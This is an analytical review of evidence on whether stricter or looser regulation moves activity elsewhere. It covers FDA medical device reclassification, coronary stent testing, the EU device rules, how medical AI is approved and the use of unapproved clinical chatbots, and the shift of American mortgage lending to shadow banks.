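The 600% rise in new firms started from a very low base, with each device type going from one new firm every 14 years to about one every two years. Patent quality also seems to have improved, since other inventors cited the patents more and investors valued them more highly. Firms with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%, so knowing the procedure had been an advantage.

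The results for moves from Class II to I are less secure. When Rogers used a statistical method designed for counts, the rise in new firms was no longer distinguishable from chance. Prices of medical procedures that used these devices did fall. Rogers reports a 32% drop, but the estimate is 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, or about 27%. That estimate covers only 15 device types, which a language model matched to procedures. When human coders matched 48 types, the fall was about 13%. After moves from Class III to II, prices hardly changed.

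The timing suggests that strict review had delayed some devices and prevented others. Submissions jumped as soon as a device type entered Class II, probably because firms had products ready that the old review was holding up. Patents rose gradually over several years, as they would if firms were starting research they had previously considered not worth the cost.

### Did the new activity come from elsewhere?

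The extra patents and devices would matter less if firms had dropped work on similar devices to produce them. Rogers checked device types closely related to the reclassified ones and found no statistically significant change.

For FDA submissions, the evidence against large displacement is fairly reassuring. Each related type lost an estimated 0.06 submissions a year, while a reclassified type gained 3.0. Even the lower end of a rough 95% range, a loss of about 0.5, is only a sixth of that gain. The evidence for patents is weaker. Each related type lost an estimated 2.4 patents a year, while a reclassified type gained 11.6, and the range extends to a loss of about 5.5, almost half the gain. A moderate amount of displacement could have gone undetected, especially if a reclassified type had several closely related types.

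If strict review had pushed firms into neighbouring device types with easier rules, relaxing it should have drawn them back, and activity in those types should have fallen. The same figures show no clear sign of that. Rogers's explanation is that inventors specialise. Many are practising doctors who work on the devices they use, and a contact lens specialist wouldn't switch to bone scanners just because the rules are easier.

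But this test detects only movement between device types under the FDA, not moves to another country or to products outside the FDA's authority. Rogers suggests that the early jump in submissions came partly from devices already approved in Europe, where the rules were more lenient. American review had delayed the use of those devices at home while they were used abroad. Without a count of them, nobody can calculate a leakage rate from these results.

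### Lighter review and reported injuries

Rogers concludes that serious adverse events, such as deaths and hospitalisations, did not increase, but this is too strong for moves from Class III to II. In the preferred comparison, reported hospitalisations rose by about three per device type per year, from an average of 0.25, a statistically significant increase. The other two comparisons showed similar increases, with wider margins of error. Reported deaths rose by about 0.9 a year, though this could more easily be due to chance than the rise in hospitalisations.

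These report counts don't show the risk to each patient. With several times as many new devices arriving, more people were probably using them. Rogers could link only 3 of the 12 device types to the number of procedures, too few to determine the risk per patient. The paper's rough cost-benefit calculation puts the cost of possible extra deaths and hospitalisations at $10.9 million per device type per year and the value of extra patents at $32 million.

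After moves from Class II to I, by contrast, reported hospitalisations were 61–71% lower than Rogers would have expected without the change. Fiedler points to a problem with these figures in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version of Rogers's paper. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as many of these devices moved to Class I, so the number of reports surged for devices of all kinds. This explains how the results can show a fall of about 1.8 hospitalisations a year when the average before the change was only 0.14. The fall is mostly a smaller rise than other devices had. The two groups had similar trends when there were hardly any reports, but that is weak evidence that they would have stayed similar once reports multiplied.

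The December 2025 version partly addresses this. Reports from hospitals and other sources, which the database already covered before 1996, also fell, and product recalls fell by about half. The recall data start only in 2000, but the reclassified devices and the comparison group had similar recall rates at first and diverged about seven years after the change. This supports a real improvement in safety, though its size is uncertain.

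Rogers counts a fifth of patents' market value as a benefit to society, assuming the rest is business taken from competitors. Fiedler questions whether a fifth is the right share and how the cost of research is accounted for. Fiedler also doubts that the Class III results would hold for other devices, because the types the FDA chose to move were very different from those it left. Rogers accepts that the estimates apply to the less risky types within each class. Rogers also reports that older device types did better after a move, with the estimated effect on safety turning favourable about 30 years after introduction for Class III and 63 years for Class II. The Class III figure is based on only 25 device types.

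### The loss of a legal defence

Rogers argues that removing checks made products safer because it also removed a defence in court. In the early 1990s, a manufacturer could often defeat an injured patient's claim by showing that the FDA had cleared its Class II device. The manufacturer of a Class I device had no clearance to cite, so it faced a greater risk of paying damages and had more reason to prevent injuries.

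The risk of large damages should matter less to small firms, which can escape them through bankruptcy, and the results are consistent with this. The chance of patenting a safety improvement rose by more than 150% among the largest firms. It rose less among smaller firms, whose serious adverse events also fell less. Large companies don't seem to have avoided the risk by creating subsidiaries. Only one of the 20 new spinal implant makers that Rogers checked was a subsidiary, although these firms had entered after a move from Class III to II.

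In another reclassification, in 2015, the FDA moved more than 200 device types from Class II to Class I. Manufacturers had already lost the liability defence for most of them, so if liability caused the earlier improvement, safety should not have changed this time. Neither serious adverse events nor recalls changed noticeably.

The dates are a problem for this explanation. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court weakened the defence for Class II devices in general. In slides on the earlier version, Rogers described only Class III devices as protected after that year. If so, the device types that moved to Class I in 1998 had little protection left to lose, and those that stayed in Class II had also lost theirs. Separate results for 1996 and 1998 would help show whether liability was the cause.

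### What testing was worth for coronary stents

Rogers studied established devices, where regulators already knew most of the risks. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) examined coronary stents, a high-risk product that was still changing quickly. A stent is a small mesh tube that a doctor inserts into a narrowed heart artery. The working paper, which became a journal article in 2020, uses data on prices and use at many American and European hospitals from 2004 to 2013.

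The FDA required proof that a stent was effective as well as safe, which often meant a large randomised trial. In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies certified only its safety. European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from, compared with 11 for American doctors. Of the stents sold in Europe, 81% never reached the United States, but these made up only 23% of the stents European doctors used. The rest reached the United States ten months later than Europe. Manufacturers, many of them American, usually launched in Europe first, so strict American review moved the first use of new stents to Europe, where they faced fewer checks.

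The extra checks produced evidence that Europe lacked. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 85% of the FDA-approved stents but only 20% of those sold solely in Europe. The trials of FDA-approved stents had 4.7 times as many patients, and recruiting the additional patients took about nine more months.

Grennan and Town tested whether this evidence mattered to doctors by comparing European use of stents that were in American trials at the time with use of stents that were not. Doctors were about equally uncertain about both groups at the start. As the trials went on, use of the stents in trials increased and became steadier, while use of the others did neither. Hospitals learned almost nothing from using the stents, probably because nobody systematically recorded which stent led to which outcome.

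Trial evidence increased adoption of medical devices, as the lemons argument predicts. But that argument assumes sellers already know the quality of their products, and Grennan and Town conclude that manufacturers were about as uncertain as doctors until the trial results came in. European hospitals also benefited from trials that manufacturers ran to satisfy American rules. If the United States had adopted Europe's lighter requirements, both the United States and Europe would have lost that information.

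Grennan and Town then estimated a model of demand and prices to find the best amount of testing. Europe could have raised the total benefit to patients, hospitals and manufacturers by 5–8% by requiring trials at least six months longer. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one. If monitoring after sale could teach doctors as much as trials do, at no extra cost, the gain could reach 19%. The analysis includes only stents that were developed, so it misses the loss from those that were never developed because testing was too expensive. Rogers's patent data capture that loss, so both studies can be right even though they support different policies.

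### Europe tightens its rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires stronger clinical evidence and puts many existing products in higher risk classes. Manufacturers also need new certificates for devices they already sell.

MedTech Europe's *European Regulations on Medical Technologies* (2024), a presentation by the industry's trade association, reports that the share of large manufacturers preferring to launch new devices in the EU fell from 72% before the Regulation applied to 39% afterwards. The share preferring the United States rose from 14% to 44%. Among small and medium-sized firms, the share preferring the EU fell from 77% to 58%, and the share preferring the United States rose from 13% to 23%.

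The figures come from a voluntary survey of 138 manufacturers, which MedTech Europe's *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024) describes in more detail. Firms with complaints may have been more likely to answer, and the association wants the rules changed. But 93% of respondents had already moved at least some products to the new rules, so the survey largely misses firms that had given up on Europe. The answers also describe preferences, and some firms might have turned to the large American market anyway.

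Even if the Regulation caused the whole change, it sent devices to another regulated market, where the FDA had long been the stricter authority on high-risk devices. Uncertainty and waiting may have mattered more than the standard of evidence. Certifying a firm's quality management took 19.5 months on average, and assessing a device's technical documents took 21.8. More than half of that time went on the stages before and after the review itself. For firms whose certificates the notified bodies had delayed or refused, the main obstacle was unclear expectations about clinical evidence, much as Stern's work on the FDA would suggest.

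Withdrawals are harder to measure. In MedTech Europe's *Survey Report analysing the availability of Medical Devices in 2022* (2022), more than half of respondents planned to reduce their range, and those firms intended to discontinue 33% of their devices. If their ranges were average in size, that would be about a sixth of all devices in the survey. But these were plans, and the EU later gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class, to certify older devices. In the 2024 survey, 29% of firms making orphan devices, which serve small groups of patients, did not intend to move any of them to the new rules, while 52% intended to move all of them.

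*The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) reports that official monitoring confirms manufacturers have discontinued devices, mostly older products and those with low sales. According to the review, the evidence is weakest on how this affects hospitals and patients, because the monitoring also relies on surveys and does not follow individual devices. A certified competitor's device may do the same job, which would mean only a change of supplier under the same rules, or doctors may have nothing suitable left, which would mean a loss of treatment.

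The evidence on research is also mixed. The 2024 survey found that manufacturers had increased their research spending, but more of them had cut back development of new devices than had expanded it. Some of the money may be going into studies that the Regulation requires for existing products.

In response to the delays, the EU will give notified bodies a total of 260 days for the four stages of an assessment, not counting permitted interruptions, starting in February 2027. From 2028, they must also publish how long certification takes and what it costs. Manufacturers have had to register their devices in a European database since May 2026, so researchers may soon be able to check which products actually left the market instead of asking manufacturers what they plan to do.

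## Where does medical AI go when approval is hard to obtain?

Most medical AI in the United States gets approval fairly quickly, because manufacturers take the 510(k) route and compare their product with an older one. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* that the median clearance time for AI devices on this route was 151 days in 2024. The median was 372 days on the De Novo route, where a manufacturer has no comparable product to cite and must show independently that its device is safe and effective. Approval is especially difficult for software that uses large language models, because its answers vary and it can respond to almost any question.

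When approval is hard to obtain, a manufacturer can make its product resemble an older one, or design and describe it so that no review applies. Doctors and patients can also use general-purpose chatbots that no regulator has approved for medicine.

### The evidence behind approved devices

By 5 December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on all of them:

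| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A test of patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient outcomes include survival, strokes, hospital readmissions and quality of life, but not diagnostic accuracy. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials.

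More than three devices may have had outcome tests. Abulibdeh and colleagues took trial numbers from the FDA's summaries and searched a medical database by product name, so they would miss a trial that a summary left out or a study that a company kept private. They didn't compare AI devices with devices without AI, so their count can't show that AI devices have weaker evidence than others. A trial that counts deaths may be excessive for software that only measures an organ on a scan.

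A looser definition of evidence gives a much higher figure. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. The public documents reported some clinical study of performance for 505 devices (56%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24%), and gave no information for the rest. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised trials, 193 used existing patient records, and about half had no reported design. Manufacturers had therefore tried at least half of the devices on clinical data, but they had rarely tested whether patients did better.

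Abulibdeh and colleagues blame this partly on investors, who value clearance more than proof of benefit, and on insurers, who cover cleared devices with or without that proof. If they are right, a manufacturer earns little extra by running a trial. Catalini and colleagues' model predicts that firms in that position will cut verification to the minimum.

### How clearance by similarity passes gaps on

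The 510(k) route creates chains of products. One manufacturer shows that its device is equivalent to an older product, a second compares its device with the first manufacturer's, and a third does the same with the second's. If nobody tested the oldest product on patients, the later manufacturers don't have to test their devices on patients either.

Small differences can also add up. Suppose the FDA accepted any device that detected up to two percentage points fewer cases than its predecessor (an invented rule). After five new versions, a device could detect ten points fewer than the original, even though each version had passed its comparison with the one before.

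The AI devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in 2024 relied on 141 predecessors, and Almarie and colleagues found that 137 of these had come through the same route. The predecessors had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years, which left little time for problems to appear.

About a third of these earlier devices were not AI devices. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, found a similar share among devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device in the chain to the next, so a manufacturer could claim equivalence to a product that did a different job. Windecker and colleagues point out that a manufacturer may still compare its new device with one that another company has voluntarily recalled.

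### Do untested devices fail more often?

Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a 6% recall rate from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In that paper, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls, which affected 60 devices (6.3%). Of the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty.

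*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later analyzed the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues and found a weaker link between recalls and the lack of a clinical study. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. With other features held constant, a typical radiology device had an estimated 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely.

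Muehlematter and colleagues judged that only a few recalls might have involved the AI component. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors press these companies to launch quickly. Large companies may also sell more units and look harder for faults, which would raise their recall rate even if their products were no worse.

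### Software that escapes review in the United States

American law exempts some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals with diagnosis and treatment. To qualify, a product must meet all four criteria in the 21st Century Cures Act. On 6 January 2026 the FDA published new guidance on how it interprets them. The table combines the list of criteria in *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026), by the law firm Honigman, with the changes that the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger describe in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026).

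| To be exempt, the software must | Change in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from monitoring equipment | Separate readings, such as blood pressure at each visit, generally don't count as a pattern |
| Display, analyse or print medical information | The information need not be something that clinicians commonly discuss, if accepted sources show that it matters for care |
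| Support or advise a health professional | The FDA will tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate |
| Let the professional check the basis of the advice, and so not rely mainly on the software | A summary of the method may be enough, with the most relevant details first |

The first criterion keeps most of today's approved AI under review, because that AI analyzes medical images. The third excludes chatbots for patients from the exemption. The exemption therefore mainly helps companies whose software advises doctors based on text and ordinary patient data.

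The third criterion changed most. In 2022 the FDA treated software as a medical device if it gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease. Under the new guidance such software still fails the criterion, but the FDA won't enforce the rules against it if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other three criteria. The FDA also dropped two earlier examples of software that needed review, including one that recommended a specific chemotherapy drug. The FDA could reverse its enforcement policy without a change in the law, so a company whose product relies on it takes a risk.

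Under the new boundary, small differences can decide whether a program needs FDA review. A program may predict a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test without review. It needs review if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or if it uses genetic data with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger complain that the FDA doesn't explain where the line falls between "24 hours" and "future".

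They also warn that risk scores can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool in many American hospitals, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A sepsis warning would probably still need review under the 2026 guidance because it is urgent, but a poor ten-year risk score could reach doctors without any official check.

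### Wellness devices and the dispute over the 2026 changes

The FDA also chooses not to enforce device rules for low-risk wellness products. On the same day in January, it extended this policy to non-invasive sensors that estimate measures such as blood pressure or blood glucose. Manufacturers must validate any values that resemble clinical ones and may not claim that the product diagnoses or treats a disease.

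Six months earlier, the FDA had sent a warning letter to WHOOP, whose wristband estimates blood pressure. The agency argued that such an estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the product needed authorisation. In the same month, it cleared the Aktiia G0, the first cuffless blood pressure monitor for sale without a prescription. Under the new policy, a company can sell a similar sensor without review if it confines its claims to fitness and wellbeing. Honigman expects companies that went through review for comparable products to be frustrated. They may still benefit from the review, since they can market their devices for medical use.

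Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Gonzalez and Newberger believe the FDA "greatly expanded" the range of wellness products and expect many more to reach the market without review. They also ask whether the agency put innovation ahead of patient safety. Honigman considers the changes limited, because the four legal criteria are the same and most of the FDA's examples of wellness products date from 2019. Both views could be right if a small change in wording affects a large and growing group of products, as it might with wearable sensors.

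Neither firm counted those products, and the FDA's list of AI devices covers only authorised ones. The list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Without a count of products outside the list, nobody can tell whether companies moved existing plans out of review or launched products that they would otherwise have abandoned. Only plans moved out of review would count towards a leakage rate.

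### The European rule

The European Union has no comparable exemption for software whose advice a doctor can check. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, so a notified body must assess it. It is Class IIb if the decision could lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery, and Class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm.

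A product's intended use determines whether these rules apply. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that a language model may face only transparency duties when a hospital uses it for administration, but becomes medical device software when it gives clinical advice about a particular patient. A European company can therefore avoid review by limiting its product's intended use, but not merely by showing doctors how the product reached its advice.

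Even a language model can be approved as a medical device. Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, reports that in 2025 Prof. Valmed, a decision support tool, became the first language model tool to receive the EU's CE mark, as a Class IIb device, more than two years after ChatGPT launched.

European approval has not always involved an outside check. Under the old rules for laboratory diagnostics, manufacturers had certified 24 of 26 AI products for digital pathology themselves, according to *Artificial intelligence in experimental and clinical in vitro analysis*. These products were already in use with little scrutiny. A regulation that has applied since May 2022 is gradually changing this by moving most such software into a class that needs independent review.

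### Health chatbots without approval

Strict rules have little effect if nobody enforces them. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) lists 16 health products that used language models, found in a November 2024 search of app stores and the web. None had approval as a medical device in the EU or the United States. Several assessed symptoms or supported diagnosis, while some did only paperwork and may not have needed approval.

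One of them, Health Tracker: BP Monitor, had an estimated 5 million downloads and included an "AI Doctor" that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Freyer and colleagues tested it with three invented patients. One reported chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight, symptoms that can indicate a blood clot in the lungs. The chatbot suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise. Two physicians judged its advice inappropriate in all three cases.

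This less scrutinized product was also unsafe, but three conversations are too few to estimate a failure rate, and newer models may do better. Freyer and colleagues didn't run the same cases on an approved product, and they had chosen the app as an extreme example. The number of downloads doesn't show how many people consulted the chatbot, since the app had other functions.

### What the 72% figure measures

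For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association (AMA) asked American doctors which of 17 listed AI uses they had incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% chose at least one, up from 48% in 2024. An AMA press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), puts the share at 81%, but that figure includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

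Much of this use has little to do with diagnosis:

| Use of AI | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

The AMA asked about tasks, not products, so its survey can't show what share of doctors used consumer chatbots at work. In *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026) cite the 72% figure alongside reports of unauthorised chatbot use, which could lead readers to connect the two.

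Other surveys come closer, but their results range from 15% to 83% because they measure different things. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports the highest figure, from a March 2026 survey of 1,165 doctors in seven countries, in which 83% used ChatGPT. This may include versions designed for clinicians, so the share who used the consumer product could be lower. *Artificial intelligence and chatbots in general surgery* reports that 62% of surgeons surveyed in Germany, Austria and Switzerland used the free version of ChatGPT, and that their most common purpose was scientific writing.

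The lowest figure is for tools that employers had not authorised. In a December 2025 survey of 518 American health professionals and administrators, 15% of doctors admitted to using one, and one in ten respondents had used one for direct patient care. Fierce Healthcare's headline, *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, also counts the 40% who had only come across such a tool. The survey's sponsor, Wolters Kluwer (2026), sells AI tools for healthcare and so benefits from concern about unauthorised ones. An employer's permission is also different from a regulator's approval, since a hospital may allow ChatGPT for paperwork although no regulator has approved it for diagnosis.

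Estimates of patients' use are weaker still. In the AMA survey, 30% of doctors believed most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said most patients told them about it. These are doctors' guesses, and they don't distinguish patients who ask about a drug's side effects from those who try to replace a consultation.

### Did chatbots replace approved tools?

The AMA's figures show that use of AI to help with diagnosis increased, but they don't separate approved products from consumer chatbots. They therefore don't show whether use of approved products fell, as it should have if chatbots had replaced them on a large scale. Direct replacement is unlikely in radiology, because a chatbot that summarises research doesn't do the job of software that reads scans.

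Some hospital staff do seem to use unapproved tools in place of approved ones. Wolters Kluwer asked people with more than five years' experience who used unapproved tools why they did so, and 42% said they wanted faster workflows, 29% were curious, and 23% found that the tools worked better than approved ones. The last group had apparently chosen an unapproved tool over an approved one. But only about 88 people in the whole survey had used an unapproved tool, so these percentages describe a small group. "Approved" again means approved by the employer.

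The best evidence of a gap comes from Britain. In January 2025, 25% of 1,005 general practitioners reported using generative AI in their practice, according to *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*. Of those users, 27% had used it to suggest possible diagnoses, or about 7% of all respondents. Freyer and colleagues had found no approved product of this kind two months earlier, so these doctors probably had no approved language model to switch from. Only 3% of respondents reported that their employer had prohibited such tools, so few were evading a ban. It is less clear whether review caused the gap, since a careful company could also have held back a diagnostic product because its answers were unreliable.

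Doctors might have adopted chatbots even if approval had been easy. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* cites a Pew Research Center survey in which the share of employed American adults who used ChatGPT for work rose from 8% in 2023 to 28% in 2025. In the AMA survey, 77% of doctors used AI at least weekly in their private lives. They already knew these free tools and could easily start using them for notes and summaries, which often don't require medical device approval.

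On this evidence, most chatbot use by doctors seems to have grown independently of approval barriers, in lightly regulated tasks, while a smaller part seems to fill a gap in diagnosis. Nobody can yet estimate a leakage rate from this evidence. A fairer test would compare similar hospitals before and after some of them gained an approved language model, to see whether doctors at those hospitals used consumer chatbots less.

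Doctors' use of private chatbot accounts can create risks even if it replaced no other tool. Weatherhead and colleagues simulated conversations in which a doctor gave a chatbot a patient's details one at a time, such as age group, sex and diagnosis, but no name. They drew 5,000 patients from an artificial population of about 133,000. For 80% of them, the information given came to match fewer than five people, typically after seven details. To identify a patient, an outsider would still need the conversation and a database to match it against. Details entered into an approved tool could also identify a patient, but a hospital can require the supplier by contract to protect them, while a doctor with a private account cannot.

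### A strong trial of AI in mammography

AI-supported breast cancer screening shows that developers can obtain much stronger evidence than most approved devices have. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) reported a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and false alarms did not increase. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this could be due to chance. In January 2026, ecancer reported that interim results had shown a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload.

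The trial gives hospitals reason to buy because it found better detection and less work. It doesn't establish that fewer women die, and it tested only one way of using AI in a Swedish screening programme, so a manufacturer of a different mammography product can't assume that its software would do as well. But the manufacturer may be able to avoid the cost of such a trial by taking the 510(k) route, which weakens the incentive to run one.

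In the AMA survey, 88% of doctors considered it important for adoption that a trusted body had validated a tool's safety and efficacy. About 43% of the 521 AI devices in one study lacked clinical validation data, and the study's first author warned that the missing evidence could slow adoption, MedTech Dive reported. Yet the fastest-growing use in the AMA survey was summarizing research, which doctors can do with a chatbot that has no official approval.

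It is still unclear whether the Swedish results increased adoption. The AMA survey ended on 2 February 2026, too early to capture a response, and it did not ask about mammography separately. Radiologists also used AI on mammograms before the full results appeared, so current use can't all be a response to them. A convincing study would compare how quickly screening programmes bought the tested system and its untested rivals before and after January 2026. If purchases of both rose equally, falling prices or a shortage of radiologists could explain the increase just as well as the trial.

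## Did tighter bank rules move lending to fintech firms?

Unlike medical AI, American mortgage lending has a count of the business done outside the rules. Most mortgage lenders, whether or not they are banks, must report their loans under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, so researchers can see which lenders gain business when banks pull back. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) used these reports in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* to study shadow banks, lenders that take no insured deposits and so escape much of bank regulation.

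Between 2007 and 2015, shadow banks' share of new mortgages rose from roughly 30% to 50%. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which helps people with low incomes or weak credit buy homes, their share rose from about 45% to 75%. Part of the growth came from fintech lenders, which handle nearly the whole application online without a loan officer. Quicken Loans was the largest. Fintech lenders' share of all new mortgages rose from about 3% to 12%, so conventional shadow banks accounted for slightly more than half of the growth.

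Regulators tightened the rules for banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and online lending improved in the same years. Either change could explain why banks lost market share.

### Four new burdens on banks

To separate the two, Buchak and colleagues looked at four changes that fell mainly on banks:

- Capital requirements rose. Banks' average capital ratio went from 22% of risk-weighted assets in 2008 to 27% in 2015, and a bank can raise this ratio by lending less.
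- Mortgage servicing rights became more expensive to hold. These are rights to collect borrowers' payments for a fee, and a rule completed in 2013 required banks to hold more capital against them.
- Lawsuits over conduct before and during the crisis led to large settlements. Traditional banks were the targets in 98% of them.
- A lenient supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), closed in 2011. Its duties passed to stricter agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender that later failed, had earlier switched from the OCC to the OTS.

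These changes applied nationwide but affected some banks more than others, and each bank lends more in some counties than in others. Buchak and colleagues calculated each county's exposure from the banks that lent there in 2008. They compared the growth of shadow banks across counties up to 2015, adjusting for population and banks' initial market share. The table shows the extra growth in a county that was one standard deviation more exposed, a fairly ordinary difference between counties.

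| Burden | Extra rise in shadow banks' market share (percentage points) | Extra rise in shadow banks' lending (as % of all lending in 2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital requirements | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Servicing rights | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Lawsuits | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Closure of the OTS | 1.2 | 5.2 |

On average, shadow banks' market share rose by about 20 points and their lending by 27% of the 2008 total.

The timing supports the link with regulation. In the counties most exposed to the rule on servicing rights, shadow banks' share jumped in 2013, when the Federal Reserve completed the rule. In the counties where the OTS had supervised the most lending, the share jumped in 2011, when the agency closed.

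Capital ratios are harder to interpret, because a bank's ratio also rises when fewer people want loans. Buchak and colleagues therefore looked at places where banks had lost the most capital from 2006 to 2008 and so had the most to rebuild, and found that shadow banks grew more there. But banks may have lost the most where the housing market was weakest, and borrowers in those places may have differed in other ways.

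### How much of the gap did shadow banks fill?

Buchak and colleagues conclude that shadow banks only "partially filled" the gaps that banks left. They don't report a leakage rate, but their estimates allow a rough calculation. Suppose a county had 100 units of mortgage lending in 2008, 70 from banks and 30 from shadow banks. With average growth, shadow banks would lend 57 units in 2015, half of the market, so banks would also lend 57. If capital pressure were one standard deviation higher, shadow banks would lend 60.4, or 53.4% of the market, and banks would lend 52.7. Banks would therefore lend 4.3 less and shadow banks 3.4 more, a leakage rate of about 0.8. The figures for servicing rights give the same rate.

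This is more than double the rate of 0.33 for British banks, but it covers every kind of shadow bank, while the British figure covers only the branches of foreign banks. It is also less certain because it combines national averages with two separate estimates.

The calculation doesn't work for lawsuits or the closure of the OTS. It implies that banks lent slightly more in the exposed counties (58.6 and 59.3 instead of 57) because total lending there grew faster. Shadow banks still gained market share, but some of their extra lending probably came from stronger local demand.

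### The split between regulation and technology

Buchak and colleagues estimate that regulation accounts for roughly 60% of shadow banks' growth and technology for roughly 30%. These figures come from a model in which borrowers choose among banks, fintech lenders and conventional shadow banks based on interest rates and service quality. Lenders in the model set rates to maximise profit, and new ones enter the market until profits fall to zero.

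Regulation enters the model as γ (gamma), the chance that a bank is free to lend to a borrower who would otherwise choose it. Buchak and colleagues set γ at 1 in 2008 and calculate it for later years from

log γ = α(r_b − r_n) + log(s_b / s_n) + q

Here r_b and r_n are the interest rates at a typical bank and a typical conventional shadow bank, and s_b and s_n are their market shares. α measures how strongly borrowers respond to interest rates. The model fixes q, the quality of the shadow bank's service compared with the bank's, at its 2008 level.

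In an invented example, the bank and the shadow bank always charge the same rate. The bank makes 1.5 times as many loans as the shadow bank in 2008, and they make the same number in 2015. Neither prices nor service can explain the change, so γ must have fallen to 1/1.5, or about 0.67. In the model, the whole decline is due to regulation, which has apparently stopped a third of the bank's loans.

Buchak and colleagues then reran the years from 2008 to 2015 with only one of the two changes at a time:

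| What changes after 2008 | Fintech lenders' market share | Other shadow banks' market share | All shadow banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only bank regulation | +1 point | +11 points | +12 points |
| Only fintech lenders' service | +8.3 points | −2 points | +6 points |

In the model, regulation accounts for 12 points of the actual rise of about 20, technology accounts for 6, and 2 are unexplained. Tighter rules seem to have moved lending mainly to conventional shadow banks. On their own, they would have added only about one point to fintech lenders' share, and technology explains about 90% of those lenders' growth.

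The split depends on attributing to regulation everything that prices and service can't explain. If bank managers became more cautious after the crisis and would have cut lending under the old rules too, the estimated regulatory burden would include the effect of their caution. It would also include the effect of any improvement in conventional shadow banks' service relative to banks, because the model holds that difference constant. The estimated burden did begin to grow substantially after 2011, as new capital rules and lawsuits took effect, so regulation is a plausible cause, but the 60% figure is not precise.

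The 60% is also not a leakage rate, because it doesn't take into account how much lending banks lost.

### Higher prices, similar defaults

Fintech lenders charged 14–16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than other shadow banks, and 13 more than banks, for similar loans in the same area and quarter. On a $300,000 loan, 15 basis points is about $450 in the first year. Buchak and colleagues think borrowers pay more for convenience. They cite research by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, who found that fintech lenders processed applications about 20% faster.

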